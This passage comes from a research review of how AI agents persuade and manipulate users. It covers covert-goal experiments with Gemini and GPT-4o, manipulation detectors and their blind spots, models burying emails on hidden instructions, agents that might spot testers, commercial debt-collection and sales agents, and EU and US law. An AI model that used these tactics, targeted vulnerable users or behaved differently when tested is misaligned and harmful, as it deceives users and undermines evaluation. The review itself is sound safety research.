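These were mostly coding tasks with automated graders, so they are indirect evidence about chatbots and their customers. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can be a reward-seeker in one setting and not in another. Their tests also separated the grader from the user, whereas users do the grading when a model is trained on thumbs-up ratings. The conflict would then be between what users reward and what is good for them, which the study didn't test.

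The effect may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This is a reason not to assume that any reinforcement learning will turn a model into a reward-seeker. It doesn't refute the o3 result, because Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, and the replication was a project for a training course.

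Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, examines what kind of training makes this more likely. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same total amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a simplified mathematical model.

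This could happen because a habit that helps on every task has more chances to be rewarded than a trick that works on only one. Suppose a model has 1,000 practice runs spread evenly over ten tasks. A trick that works on one task can earn rewards in at most 100 runs, while the habit of working out what the grader wants could earn them in all 1,000. If the same runs cover 100 tasks, each trick can earn rewards in at most ten runs, but the habit could still earn them in all 1,000.

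Training with many simulated users helps prevent overfitting, but if the prediction also holds for conversations, the variety could favour a more general habit of working out what makes each user give in. This is an extrapolation, because the prediction is about varied environments, while TRIP's users all take part in the same two tasks. TRIP's small planner is also much less likely to be a reward-seeker than a large language model trained directly on whether people say yes.

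## What do hidden objectives do to real users, and can tests detect them in advance?

Williams and colleagues trained their models on ratings from simulated users, so their results can't show how much a hidden objective would sway a real person. Researchers can test this by writing such an objective into a model's prompt and seeing what people believe and do after talking to it. They don't need a model that developed the objective through training.

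### Policies, funds and supplements

In the largest experiment of this kind, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of the company's model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two food supplements. About a third of them then read six cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, whose prompt gave it the covert goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these chats, the prompt also included instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while in the other half it prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing information.

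Everyone then gave their opinion again and made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or 180 rupees. In the finance studies, they could ask to speak to a financial adviser and invest an extra bonus in the plan they had just made. In the health studies, they could ask to speak to a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the non-profits, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

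The table shows the main results as shares of participants, followed by odds ratios comparing each of the two kinds of chat with the cards. "Switched sides" includes only people who had leaned the other way at the start.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and cues | Odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 and 2.10 |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 and 3.44 |
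| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 and 1.42 |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 and 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 and 1.52 |
| Health: paid for the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 and 1.16 |

Gemini had the most influence in finance. Among people who already leaned towards the fund it promoted, 49% became much more committed after a chat with cues and 42% after one without, compared with 17% after the cards (odds ratios 4.76 and 3.53). In health, Gemini beat the cards only at getting people to switch sides, and only when instructed to use cues.

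Participants' opinions changed more than their actions. The differences in donations and supplement purchases could be due to chance. The rise in investment is statistically significant, but the measure includes anyone who invested the bonus in their own plan, even if that plan favoured the fund Gemini had argued against. Some people may have invested simply because talking a plan through made them surer of it.

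The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in only five of 12. In the policy and health studies, Indians were more likely to sign, donate, ask for advice or pay, although fewer of them had become more convinced of their opinion. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. But the figures don't show that AI manipulation works better in India, because they combine participants who chatted with the AI and participants who read cards. Indians may have been readier to sign or pay in either case.

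### Separating the objective from the conversation

The comparison with cards mixes several effects. A chat is longer than six cards, answers people's questions and may hold their attention better. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that chatting helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. The cards in the health studies also looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which makes Gemini look weaker there. To isolate the effect of a hidden objective, researchers need to compare two chats, only one of which has the objective.

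Shen and colleagues tested how hidden objectives affect users in their PUPPET experiment with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant picked an everyday question about money, work, health, privacy or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some versions of the assistant had a harmful hidden objective, such as steering people towards spending or encouraging overwork. Others had a helpful one, such as pointing out cheaper options or recommending rest. A control group had an assistant with no hidden objective. Before and after the chat, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement related to the objective.

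In the first version of their March 2026 paper, Shen and colleagues report that harmful objectives moved people about 10 points in the intended direction. Helpful objectives had no significant effect, and the control group moved by an average of 1.4 points. Individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so many people didn't move or moved the other way.

Shen and colleagues attribute the larger effect of harmful persuasion to what users believed at the start. Most people already agree that rest is good for them, so an assistant that recommends it can change their beliefs very little. This explanation is probably right, so the result doesn't establish that AI is better at harmful persuasion than at helpful persuasion. A fair comparison would need people who start equally far from the belief that each objective promotes. The result is still worrying for users,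 because the beliefs that can shift the most may be the sensible ones they already hold.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave each of 233 people three scenarios about shopping or about emotional problems and measured their choices between specific options. In one shopping scenario, the participant needs a fitness tracker and has a fixed budget. Of the four trackers on offer, one suits the request, and the others are a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an expensive one with unnecessary features, and one whose subscription fees eventually exceed the budget. In the emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a close friend, the best option is to tackle the problem, and the bad ones are avoidance, venting and self-blame.

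Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent's prompt promised it 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and none for the good one. A third agent had the same objective and also a list of psychological tactics. The odds ratios for rating the targeted bad option above the best one, compared with the neutral agent, were:

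- 5.24 for the manipulative agent and 7.96 for the one with tactics, in the shopping scenarios
- 5.52 and 5.71, in the emotional scenarios

Sabour and colleagues call these findings preliminary, because the choices were hypothetical and the stakes were low. The odds ratios are also hard to compare with DeepMind's, because the neutral agent in their study gave good advice. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

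The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two. The 3,700 participants chose between two providers of a savings plan and earned more for choosing well. Both plans tracked the same index, but each provider was cheaper on one of two fees, which made it hard to see which cost less overall. About 64% of people chose the better provider without advice. This rose to 87% when an AI chatbot recommended the better provider and fell to 34% when it recommended the worse one.

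The odds of choosing the worse provider were therefore:

- with biased advice: 0.66 / 0.34 = 1.94
- without advice: 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56
- with good advice: 0.13 / 0.87 = 0.15

Biased advice multiplied the odds of a bad choice by about 3.5 compared with no advice, and by 13 compared with good advice. The right comparison depends on what the user would otherwise have done, since a biased chatbot harms someone who would have decided alone less than someone who would have used an honest chatbot. Large odds ratios like those from Sabour and colleagues partly reflect how helpful the neutral agent was.

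### What a profile adds

Half of the hidden-objective assistants in PUPPET also received a profile of the user's demographics, personality, moral values and life goals. The profile made no significant difference (p = 0.35). With a harmful objective, the average shift was 10.4 points with the profile and 9.7 without it. With a helpful objective, it was −0.4 with the profile and −2.8 without it.

Teeny and Matz had argued that trials that found little or no benefit from personalisation used data that were too simple. PUPPET's profiles were much richer, but the result was similar. However, Shen and colleagues had only about 345 people on each side of this comparison, so the average gain of 1.5 points has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way. They couldn't have detected a gain of half a point, like the one in the largest political trial, and their data are also compatible with a gain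 of 4 points. As in that trial, the assistant without a profile could still adapt to what people told it in the chat.

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues can't isolate the effect of giving an agent the user's personality scores, because all three agents, including the neutral one, received them. This also weakens their claim that a hidden objective alone is enough to drive harm. The prompt for their simpler manipulative agent also told it to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities, so it differed from the other manipulative agent only in lacking a list of tactics. DeepMind's condition with a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive comes closer to testing a hidden objective on its own.

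Sabour and colleagues tested many traits to see whether any made people easier to sway. In the shopping scenarios, people with lower self-esteem switched to harmful options more often (p = 0.03), but with so many traits tested, one result at that level could easily be chance.

### Whether people notice

In the shopping scenarios, 87% of people who talked to the simpler manipulative agent called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86% and 87%. Signs of an ulterior motive were mentioned by 13% of shoppers who used the simpler agent, compared with 29% for the agent with tactics. Nobody asked participants directly about their suspicions, so more of them may have had some. Established sales tactics may be easier to recognise than advice that subtly favours one product.

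DeepMind's participants were also fairly trusting. After discussing a policy with a Gemini model that had a covert goal, they rated it 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective. The rating was 3.5 when the model's prompt had told it to manipulate them.

Even a warning may not help much. The University of Bayreuth researchers presented one chatbot as a bank's AI and told participants that the bank could profit from their choice, but this didn't measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. Customers can easily understand that a seller has a conflict of interest and still not know which recommendation is wrong.

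### Counting manipulative cues

If users can't reliably spot manipulation, developers have to look for it before release. DeepMind measured propensity (how often a model uses manipulative cues) separately from efficacy (how much people's beliefs or actions change). In the policy studies, another language model checked Gemini's replies for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception or the sources around them.

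When the prompt told Gemini to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when the prompt gave it only a covert goal. So a developer can get manipulation without asking for it. Although replies with cues were more than three times as common under the explicit instruction, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly. In finance and health, where the researchers didn't count cues, the instruction to manipulate had a significantly larger effect than the covert goal alone on three of eight outcomes. Cues may well work in some settings, but their frequency is a poor guide to how much a model influences people.

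Some cues might backfire. People changed less in the direction Gemini was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on people's sources. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of comparisons they made. Gemini may also have used guilt or fear in response to people who were already resisting.

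The counts are uncertain. The judge model labelled about 95% of clear examples correctly, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. People evidently find it hard to agree on what counts as a guilt trip, since in a small further check, experts agreed only weakly with the judge (0.15) and no better than chance with ordinary raters (−0.05), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

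A list of eight cues also misses any tactic that isn't on it. TRIP's invented children fit none of the eight definitions, and neither does leaving out an inconvenient fact. An agent could use calm, friendly language and omit a tracker's subscription fee without showing any of the eight cues.

Testing with simulated users also distorts the results. In DeepMind's simulated conversations, 64.5% of replies contained cues when the prompt asked for them, and 22.3% did when the model had only a covert goal. Both rates were more than double those with people. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants behave differently from real ones. They also note that researchers can prompt a model more aggressively when no human will read its replies, so the gap may not come entirely from the simulated users. In either case, the cue rate in simulation is not a reliable estimate of the rate with customers.

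### Predicting how far people will move

Shen and colleagues tested whether scores from several existing detectors of deception and manipulation correlated with how far people's beliefs moved in their PUPPET conversations. Three showed almost no correlation (between −0.02 and 0.04). The best detector, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14.

The detectors may still be good at identifying manipulative tactics, since a guilt trip counts as one even if it leaves the user unmoved. But a developer can't use them to estimate how much an agent influences people, or assume that an agent is harmless because they flag nothing in its transcripts.

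Asking a model to predict the change directly worked better. Four language models read each conversation and the participant's initial rating, then estimated the final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o's predictions accounted for only about 21% of the variation in the actual changes (the square of the correlation). Adding the user's profile raised DeepSeek's correlation to 0.42 and made almost no difference to the others.

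The models' predictions look less accurate by the size of their errors than by their correlations. GPT-4o's typical error (root mean square) was 20 points on the 100-point scale, and Llama 3.1's was 21.9. Predicting that no one would change their mind would have given a typical error of about 22 points, judging by the spread of the actual changes.

The comparison with the older detectors isn't quite fair either, because those use only the text, and the initial rating is also a useful clue. A rating that starts at 95 can't rise by more than five points, and people who give extreme ratings tend to give less extreme ones the second time. Comparing the models with a simple formula based only on the initial rating would show how much they learned from the conversation.

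Prediction could still be useful for screening. A developer could have people read the conversations with the largest predicted shifts. But a prediction of no change isn't enough to clear an individual conversation. The method also requires conversations with realistic users, so it can't assess an agent that nobody has talked to yet.

### Rankings that change with the task

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested whether a model that manipulates in one setting also does so in others. The researchers put six models through 13,590 scenarios in six tasks, all with simulated or scripted counterparts. In the sales task, a scripted buyer asks five factual questions about a product, and the researchers check the seller's answers against the product's true features. This catches false or misleading claims without asking a judge whether the language sounds manipulative.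 In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 tokens according to how much each says it values them, and overstating the value by more than 10% counts as manipulation.

The researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five tasks, using prompts that permitted manipulation, and compared the rankings. The average correlation between tasks was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs of tasks had negative correlations. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly everything for itself in a game about contributing to a common pool, but gave false or misleading answers to only about 19% of the buyer's questions in another task.

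With only six models, a correlation between two rankings can easily be 0.4 or −0.4 by chance, so the results for single pairs mean little. An average near zero over ten pairs is better evidence. It makes a strong general tendency to manipulate unlikely, but not a weak one. The tasks also measure different things. The debate score measures efficacy, which is how far the model shifts a panel of simulated jurors, while the sales score is closer to propensity. If efficacy and propensity are uncorrelated, as DeepMind found, the rankings would differ for that reason alone.

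In each task, Zaman and colleagues also varied whether the prompt forbade or permitted manipulation, how large the incentive was, and how hard it was to succeed honestly. Difficulty mattered most in sales, debate and a committee that rated candidates. For example, a seller with a good product has no need to lie about it. In bargaining and the common-pool game, the prompt and the incentive mattered more.

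They explain this by distinguishing tasks that reward false claims about facts from those that reward manipulative actions or false commitments. They then tested the idea on a sixth task, in which an assistant sorting a user's email has a hidden instruction to bury messages on a certain topic. As they had predicted, the wording of the prompt mattered more than the difficulty. This successful prediction is encouraging, but the general pattern rests on six tasks, and the difference between the two kinds of task wasn't statistically significant once they accounted for that small number (p = 0.106).

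Models also behaved very differently in the email task under the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried the messages, even with permission. Llama 3.3 buried them about 20 percentage points more often than other messages, even when the prompt told it not to let the topic affect its decisions. GPT-5.5 buried a few when the prompt encouraged selfishness but none when the prompt openly allowed manipulation, so a test that used only the most permissive prompt would have missed this behavior.

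Zaman and colleagues conclude that telling a model about an incentive has little effect unless the incentive changes the outcome of the task. That was true on average, but in the email task Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded about as strongly to such statements as to the wording about honesty, so a developer can't assume that a line about performance targets in a sales agent's prompt is harmless.

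### Testing an agent that treats people differently

All of these measurements average over users, a serious weakness if an agent manipulates only some of them. Suppose agent A uses manipulative cues in 4% of its replies to everyone. Agent B uses them in every reply to the 2% of users who are susceptible to manipulation and never with anyone else. Agent B's average is 2%, so it looks twice as safe as agent A. It would be hard to tell apart from a harmless agent, because DeepMind's judge found cues in 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model was only supposed to help the user decide.

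Recruiting people at random is an inefficient way to catch agent B, because a sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of containing none of the 2% it targets. Detecting less extreme targeting takes far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent manipulates 20% of vulnerable users and 10% of others, testers need about 200 users of each kind. If one user in 50 is vulnerable, they would have to recruit about 10,000 people at random to find 200 vulnerable users, as many as DeepMind recruited for all nine of its studies.

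Simulated users make this easier, since testers can create as many of each kind as they like. The most informative design uses matched pairs, in which both users make the same request and raise the same objections, but only one mentions being lonely or behind on the rent. Testers compare how the agent treats the two. If the judge's systematic errors affect both conversations equally, they distort this comparison less than they would an overall cue rate.

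Not every difference within a pair is a bad sign. A fundraiser that suggests a smaller donation to someone behind on the rent is adapting, but in the user's interest. Testers therefore need to record what the agent recommends and leaves out, as well as whether its treatment of the two users differs. Besides the user, the test should vary:

- The sign that sets the two users apart. Williams and colleagues' models learned to target users by their favourite colour, which a test of obvious weaknesses would miss. A developer with access to the training data can look for details that went with unusually good ratings or easy sales, and build pairs around those.
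- When the sign appears. An agent that adapts during the conversation may treat both users alike for the first few turns, so some users should reveal their situation only later.
- The cost of honesty. A charity agent has little reason to mislead anyone if most of the money reaches the children. Testers should include charities with high overheads and users who ask about them.
- The objective and the instructions. The same agent should run with its commercial goal, without it, and with prompts that range from forbidding manipulation to allowing it.
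- The task, the country and the language model behind the simulated users, because results have changed with all three.

Even a thorough test can miss a hidden objective if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Zaman and colleagues didn't measure whether suspecting a test changed their models' behaviour. This gap matters more for an agent that has learned to tell users apart, because it may recognise testers, or the simulated users they write, as another type of user.

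Simulation can identify which users an agent treats worse, but only trials with people can measure how much this harms them. Those trials tend to leave out the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. Excluding them was right, but the results may understate how much such an agent could harm someone in distress.

Researchers could instead study milder weaknesses, such as a poor understanding of fees, but they shouldn't assume they know who is vulnerable. In the Bayreuth experiment, people who chose to invest larger amounts generally knew more about finance. Over 87% of them picked the better provider without advice, but fewer than half did after misleading advice from the AI.

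## Where do people meet such agents today, and what rules and safeguards apply?

Most of the agents described so far talked to volunteers, paid participants or other programs. Companies also use conversational agents with customers, for instance to collect debts, sell goods and haggle. A few have published enough detail about their agents to allow a comparison with TRIP.

### Debt collection

*Towards Effective Automatic Debt Collection with Persona Awareness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes PAD, a system that a Chinese financial technology company used for two months. PAD follows a transcript of the phone call and suggests what an inexperienced human collector could say next, but doesn't talk to debtors itself. Some of PAD's developers later worked on TRIP.

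One part of PAD picks out remarks that reveal something about the debtor and summarises them in short statements, such as that he is unemployed. The statements cover finances, family, other debts and willingness to cooperate, and PAD keeps them from one call to the next. Another part uses them and the conversation to write a suggested strategy and reply. The strategies range from offering instalments to warning of legal action. PAD learned to imitate experienced collectors from about 50,000 of their conversations, rather than learning from a reward as TRIP's planner did.

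In the live test, 1,000 novice collectors worked either alone or with one of four systems. Those who used PAD recovered 3.31 percentage points more of the money owed than those who worked alone, the largest gain of the four. The other systems lack personas but also differ from PAD in other ways, so the test can't show how much the personas contributed.

PAD's tactics also weren't gentle when it had information about a debtor's family. With debtors who had children, experienced collectors often asked about a repayment plan and then offered instalments, while novices using PAD more often warned of damaged credit and legal consequences. The company measured money and phone calls but didn't measure what happened to the debtors.

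An agent can also pressure people it knows little about. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a large Chinese consumer lender whose AI callers phone people who have missed a payment. The software sorts a borrower's answer into one of seven types, such as asking for more time or denying the debt, and gives a scripted reply. It may suggest borrowing from family, or mention that the company could inform the borrower's "emergency contacts", who are usually parents and colleagues. The lender holds plenty of data about each borrower and uses it to help decide who gets an AI caller, but the script is the same for everyone apart from basics such as the amount owed.

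By the fifth day after the missed payment, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money from borrowers whom the AI had called than from those whom people had called. Human callers then took over, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely shrank further over the next 11 months. The data are from 2021 to 2023, and the AI callers had an obviously synthetic voice, so a modern language model might do better.

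### Selling and haggling

A much newer trial involves Javo, a sales agent for websites. Tannenbaum (2026) explains in *Selling in the Wild* that his company trained an open-weight language model, one that anyone can download and modify, on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Javo first learned to imitate the sellers' messages. It then learned from pairs of replies to prefer those that had led towards a purchase or booking over those after which the customer had stalled or left.

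From May to September 2026, a trial on 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to one of four groups: the agent Javo, a similar agent running on GPT-5.2, chat with human staff (on 20 of the sites), or no agent. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). About 8% of the visitors who could talk to Javo did so. Among visitors who chatted, purchases, bookings and enquiries were 21.6% more common with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent, and about as common with Javo as with human staff.

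Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and no outside statistician reviewed the trial. One result is also hard to believe. Javo reportedly earned 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent, but only 10.0% more than no agent. If so, the GPT-5.2 agent cut revenue by about 6% (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94), which would be odd for an optional shopping assistant that most visitors ignored.

Tannenbaum describes no user model and says that Javo didn't ask for or infer age, health or financial hardship. But a language model that learns from successful sales could learn to treat customers differently without a separate user model. The trial's planned comparisons covered factors such as device, language and price level, but not whether Javo pressed some people harder than others.

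FishBargain, from Alibaba, looks more like a research agent. It bargains for people selling second-hand goods on Xianyu, one of China's largest online flea markets. Thousands of sellers have tried it, according to *FishBargain* (Kong, Yan and colleagues, 2025). A prompted language model chooses one of seven moves, such as a counter-offer or a refusal, taking into account what the buyer might do next. FishBargain then picks a persuasive style *at random* from a list that includes emotional appeals and warnings that the item may sell out soon, so an anxious buyer is no more likely than anyone else to get the warning.

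FishBargain's planning also seems to matter less than its ability to work out what price the buyer is offering. In Kong and colleagues' tests, the basic language model closed 55.3% of deals. Adding the component that works out the buyer's price raised this to 68.2%, and the complete system reached 69.3%.

ByteDance has trained a telesales agent that is closer to TRIP. In *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the agent tries to get a potential car buyer's permission to contact them on the messaging app WeChat. It learned from about 50,000 real sales calls and then, through reinforcement learning, from simulated customers. The customer simulator was also learning to behave more realistically, so the agent couldn't rely on one fixed set of habits. In the final test, 89.6% of 500 simulated customers agreed in at least one of three calls, but only 23.8% agreed in all three. There is no report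 of live use.

This work also suggests that not every kind of varied practice helps. An agent that had practised with three different language models playing the customer persuaded 64.2% of the test customers at least once. Agents that had practised with just one model persuaded 78.8% or 84.6%, depending on the model.

Businesses meet such agents too. Walmart began using a chatbot from Pactum in 2021 to negotiate payment terms and discounts with suppliers. Less is publicly known about agents that try to talk customers out of cancelling a subscription, including whether these agents treat some customers differently from others.

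### Advertising and companion apps

In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also said it would choose ads based on the topic of the conversation and, unless users opted out, their past chats. Choosing ads this way is a form of user modelling, but it is different from planning a conversation that leads the user to buy something. Planning such a conversation would resemble the hidden sales incentive in PUPPET, the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

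Companion apps offer a simulated friend or partner, and often earn more if people keep talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that popular companion apps often responded to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting for longer. This is evidence that the apps used manipulative tactics, but not that they tailored those tactics to each user.

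### No public sign of a live TRIP

A commercial version of TRIP would talk to the user directly, estimate what sort of person they are or what they will do, and choose strategies it had learned from results. None of the documented systems is known to do all of this with real customers.

| System | Talks to the customer | Explicit user model | Learned from results | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
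| PAD | No, advises a human collector | Yes | No, imitates experts | Yes |
| Chinese lender's AI caller | Yes | No, sorts replies into seven types | No | Yes |
| FishBargain | Yes | Partly, anticipates the buyer's moves | No | Yes |
| Javo | Yes | None described | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance's telesales agent | Yes, in simulation | None described | Yes | None reported |

There is no public evidence of learned, user-specific strategy planning in a live product. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a company profiting from one would have little reason to publish the details. Javo and PAD together already contain most of the parts such a product would need.

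### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative AI. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, contains two relevant bans:

- An AI system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
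- An AI system may not materially distort people's behaviour by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require any deception.

Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the aim or the effect, and according to the Act's introductory text, nobody needs to have intended the harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025, a system may also count as manipulative because it learned manipulative techniques in training. This matters for the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced, which no developer had asked for.

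Significant harm is difficult to test for before release. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically inflict real harm on participants, so their experiments with Gemini used small stakes. They also argue that low-level harm to individuals could add up to large-scale harm to society. A developer can therefore learn that an agent sways people's decisions but still not know whether Article 5 would apply to it.

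The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation. The code mainly addresses models that could strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, including through personalised targeting in long conversations. It focuses less on businesses that use such models to build pushy sales agents.

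Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

### American rules

In the United States, much of the protection comes from general consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by other benefits. Neither test is specific to AI, but both apply when a company uses software to talk to consumers.

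State laws on chatbots have mostly focused on disclosure. A California law from 2018 bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. New York requires companion apps to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. A California law that took effect in January 2026 imposes similar duties, with extra reminders for children.

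An earlier draft of the California law would also have restricted reward tactics that encourage people to keep using an app, but legislators dropped that restriction. The law exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service. A companion app can comply with the law and still make users feel guilty for leaving, although the FTC might object.

### Company policies

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic handle manipulation in different ways. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has listed it as a dangerous capability since September 2025, out of concern that a model could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm on a large scale. The company's safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro used evidence from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

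OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour and its usage policies. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses the sales agent most directly. Businesses can restrict or adjust what Claude does for their customers, but they can't have it manipulate those customers against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency.

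Capability thresholds and rules of conduct address different problems. An ordinary shop bot could lie about a deadline without being close to dangerous at scale, while a very persuasive model might follow every rule in ordinary use and still be dangerous if misused. Neither type of policy binds a company that further trains an open-weight model, as the developers of both Javo and ByteDance's agent did.

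### A sales agent that hurries anxious customers

Suppose a shop trains a sales agent on completed sales. Without being asked to, the agent learns to tell customers who sound anxious that an offer is about to end, while letting everyone else take their time.

Applying the first ban in Article 5 requires deciding whether the technique is manipulative or deceptive. Telling a customer that an offer is about to end is deceptive if it isn't. If the deadline is real, the agent is giving the customer relevant information, and the objection is that it does so only when anxiety will make the customer overreact. A regulator could call that manipulative, but it would be harder to prove.

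The shop could measure whether the technique distorts decisions. Suppose 10% of anxious customers buy when the agent gives them time and 15% buy when it hurries them. Then at least a third of the hurried buyers ((15 − 10) / 15) wouldn't have bought without the pressure. But they may still have made an informed choice, so the regulator would still have to show that the pressure impaired their judgement.

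Whether the second ban applies depends on why the customer is anxious. A nervous temperament isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, but an anxiety disorder might count as a disability, and being behind on the rent might count as an economic situation.

Most such cases would fail the requirement of significant harm. The table compares a $60 jacket with an expensive $3,000 loan to someone behind on the rent. It also includes the EU's 2005 consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The verdicts are interpretations, not court rulings.

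| What the agent does | Article 5, manipulative technique | Article 5, vulnerability | 2005 consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| False deadline for the jacket | Probably not, harm too small | Probably not | Banned |
| Real deadline for the jacket | Probably not | Probably not | Probably allowed |
| False deadline for the loan | Probably banned | Probably banned | Banned |
| Real deadline for the loan | Doubtful | Possibly banned | Possibly banned |

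The older law handles the jacket case better because it bans outright false claims of limited availability made to rush a decision, without requiring proof of significant harm. It also covers sellers who knowingly exploit a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement, which could include the loan case. A shop might reply that it didn't know about the misfortune because only the agent had detected it.

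Article 5 mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that the harm from thousands of unwanted jackets should be counted together. American law is clearer on this point, because the FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. A false deadline would also be deceptive under American law, whatever the customer's state of mind.

All of these rules are hard to enforce against an agent that uses a deadline to hurry only some people, because an inspector who sounds calm will never hear about the deadline. Tests with simulated customers who differ only in how calm they sound could reveal whether the agent treats them differently.

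### Does disclosure help?

An agent could disclose that it is an AI, and also that it wants to sell something. The first disclosure can have a large effect. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers offered customers a loan renewal. The callers did as well as proficient human staff when they didn't disclose that they were AI, but their success fell by about 80% when they disclosed it at the start.

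Disclosure may not have protected anyone. The loan renewal was an attractive offer, according to Choi and colleagues, and customers who learned that the caller was an AI thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. They seem to have refused because the caller was an AI, rather than because they looked more carefully at the offer. If so, disclosure would also drive people away from good advice.

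The effect may have faded as people have become used to chatbots. Javo told everyone that it was an AI and still did about as well as human sales staff. This suggests that a sales agent can now disclose that it is an AI and still sell well, although the effect of disclosure wasn't tested, since no visitor got an undisclosed Javo. If disclosure doesn't put people off, it will protect them from pressure only if it makes them more critical.

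Disclosing the sales goal is closer to what a customer needs to know, but in the Bayreuth experiment, warning people that the bank might profit from their choice didn't measurably weaken the chatbot's influence. A more specific warning might work better, for example that the agent earns more from one particular product. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because people have a right to know whose interests an agent serves, and because false claims about this are easy to disprove.

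### Limits on profile data

A company that deletes customer profiles removes one basis for targeting. The persuasion trials suggest that this would make an agent only slightly less persuasive, since profiles added little to what the agent could learn from the conversation.

Limits on what an agent remembers probably matter more where past information has direct financial value, as a buyer's purchase history does in bargaining. PAD stores what it learned in earlier calls, such as that a debtor is unemployed or has other debts. If it had to delete this, the debtor could decide again what to reveal. Nobody seems to have tested how such limits affect outcomes for customers.

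Javo's rule bans both asking about sensitive matters and inferring them. Inferring is harder to check for than asking, which shows up in the transcript. A model can react to signs of financial trouble without writing that the customer is poor, so detecting this would again require matched tests.

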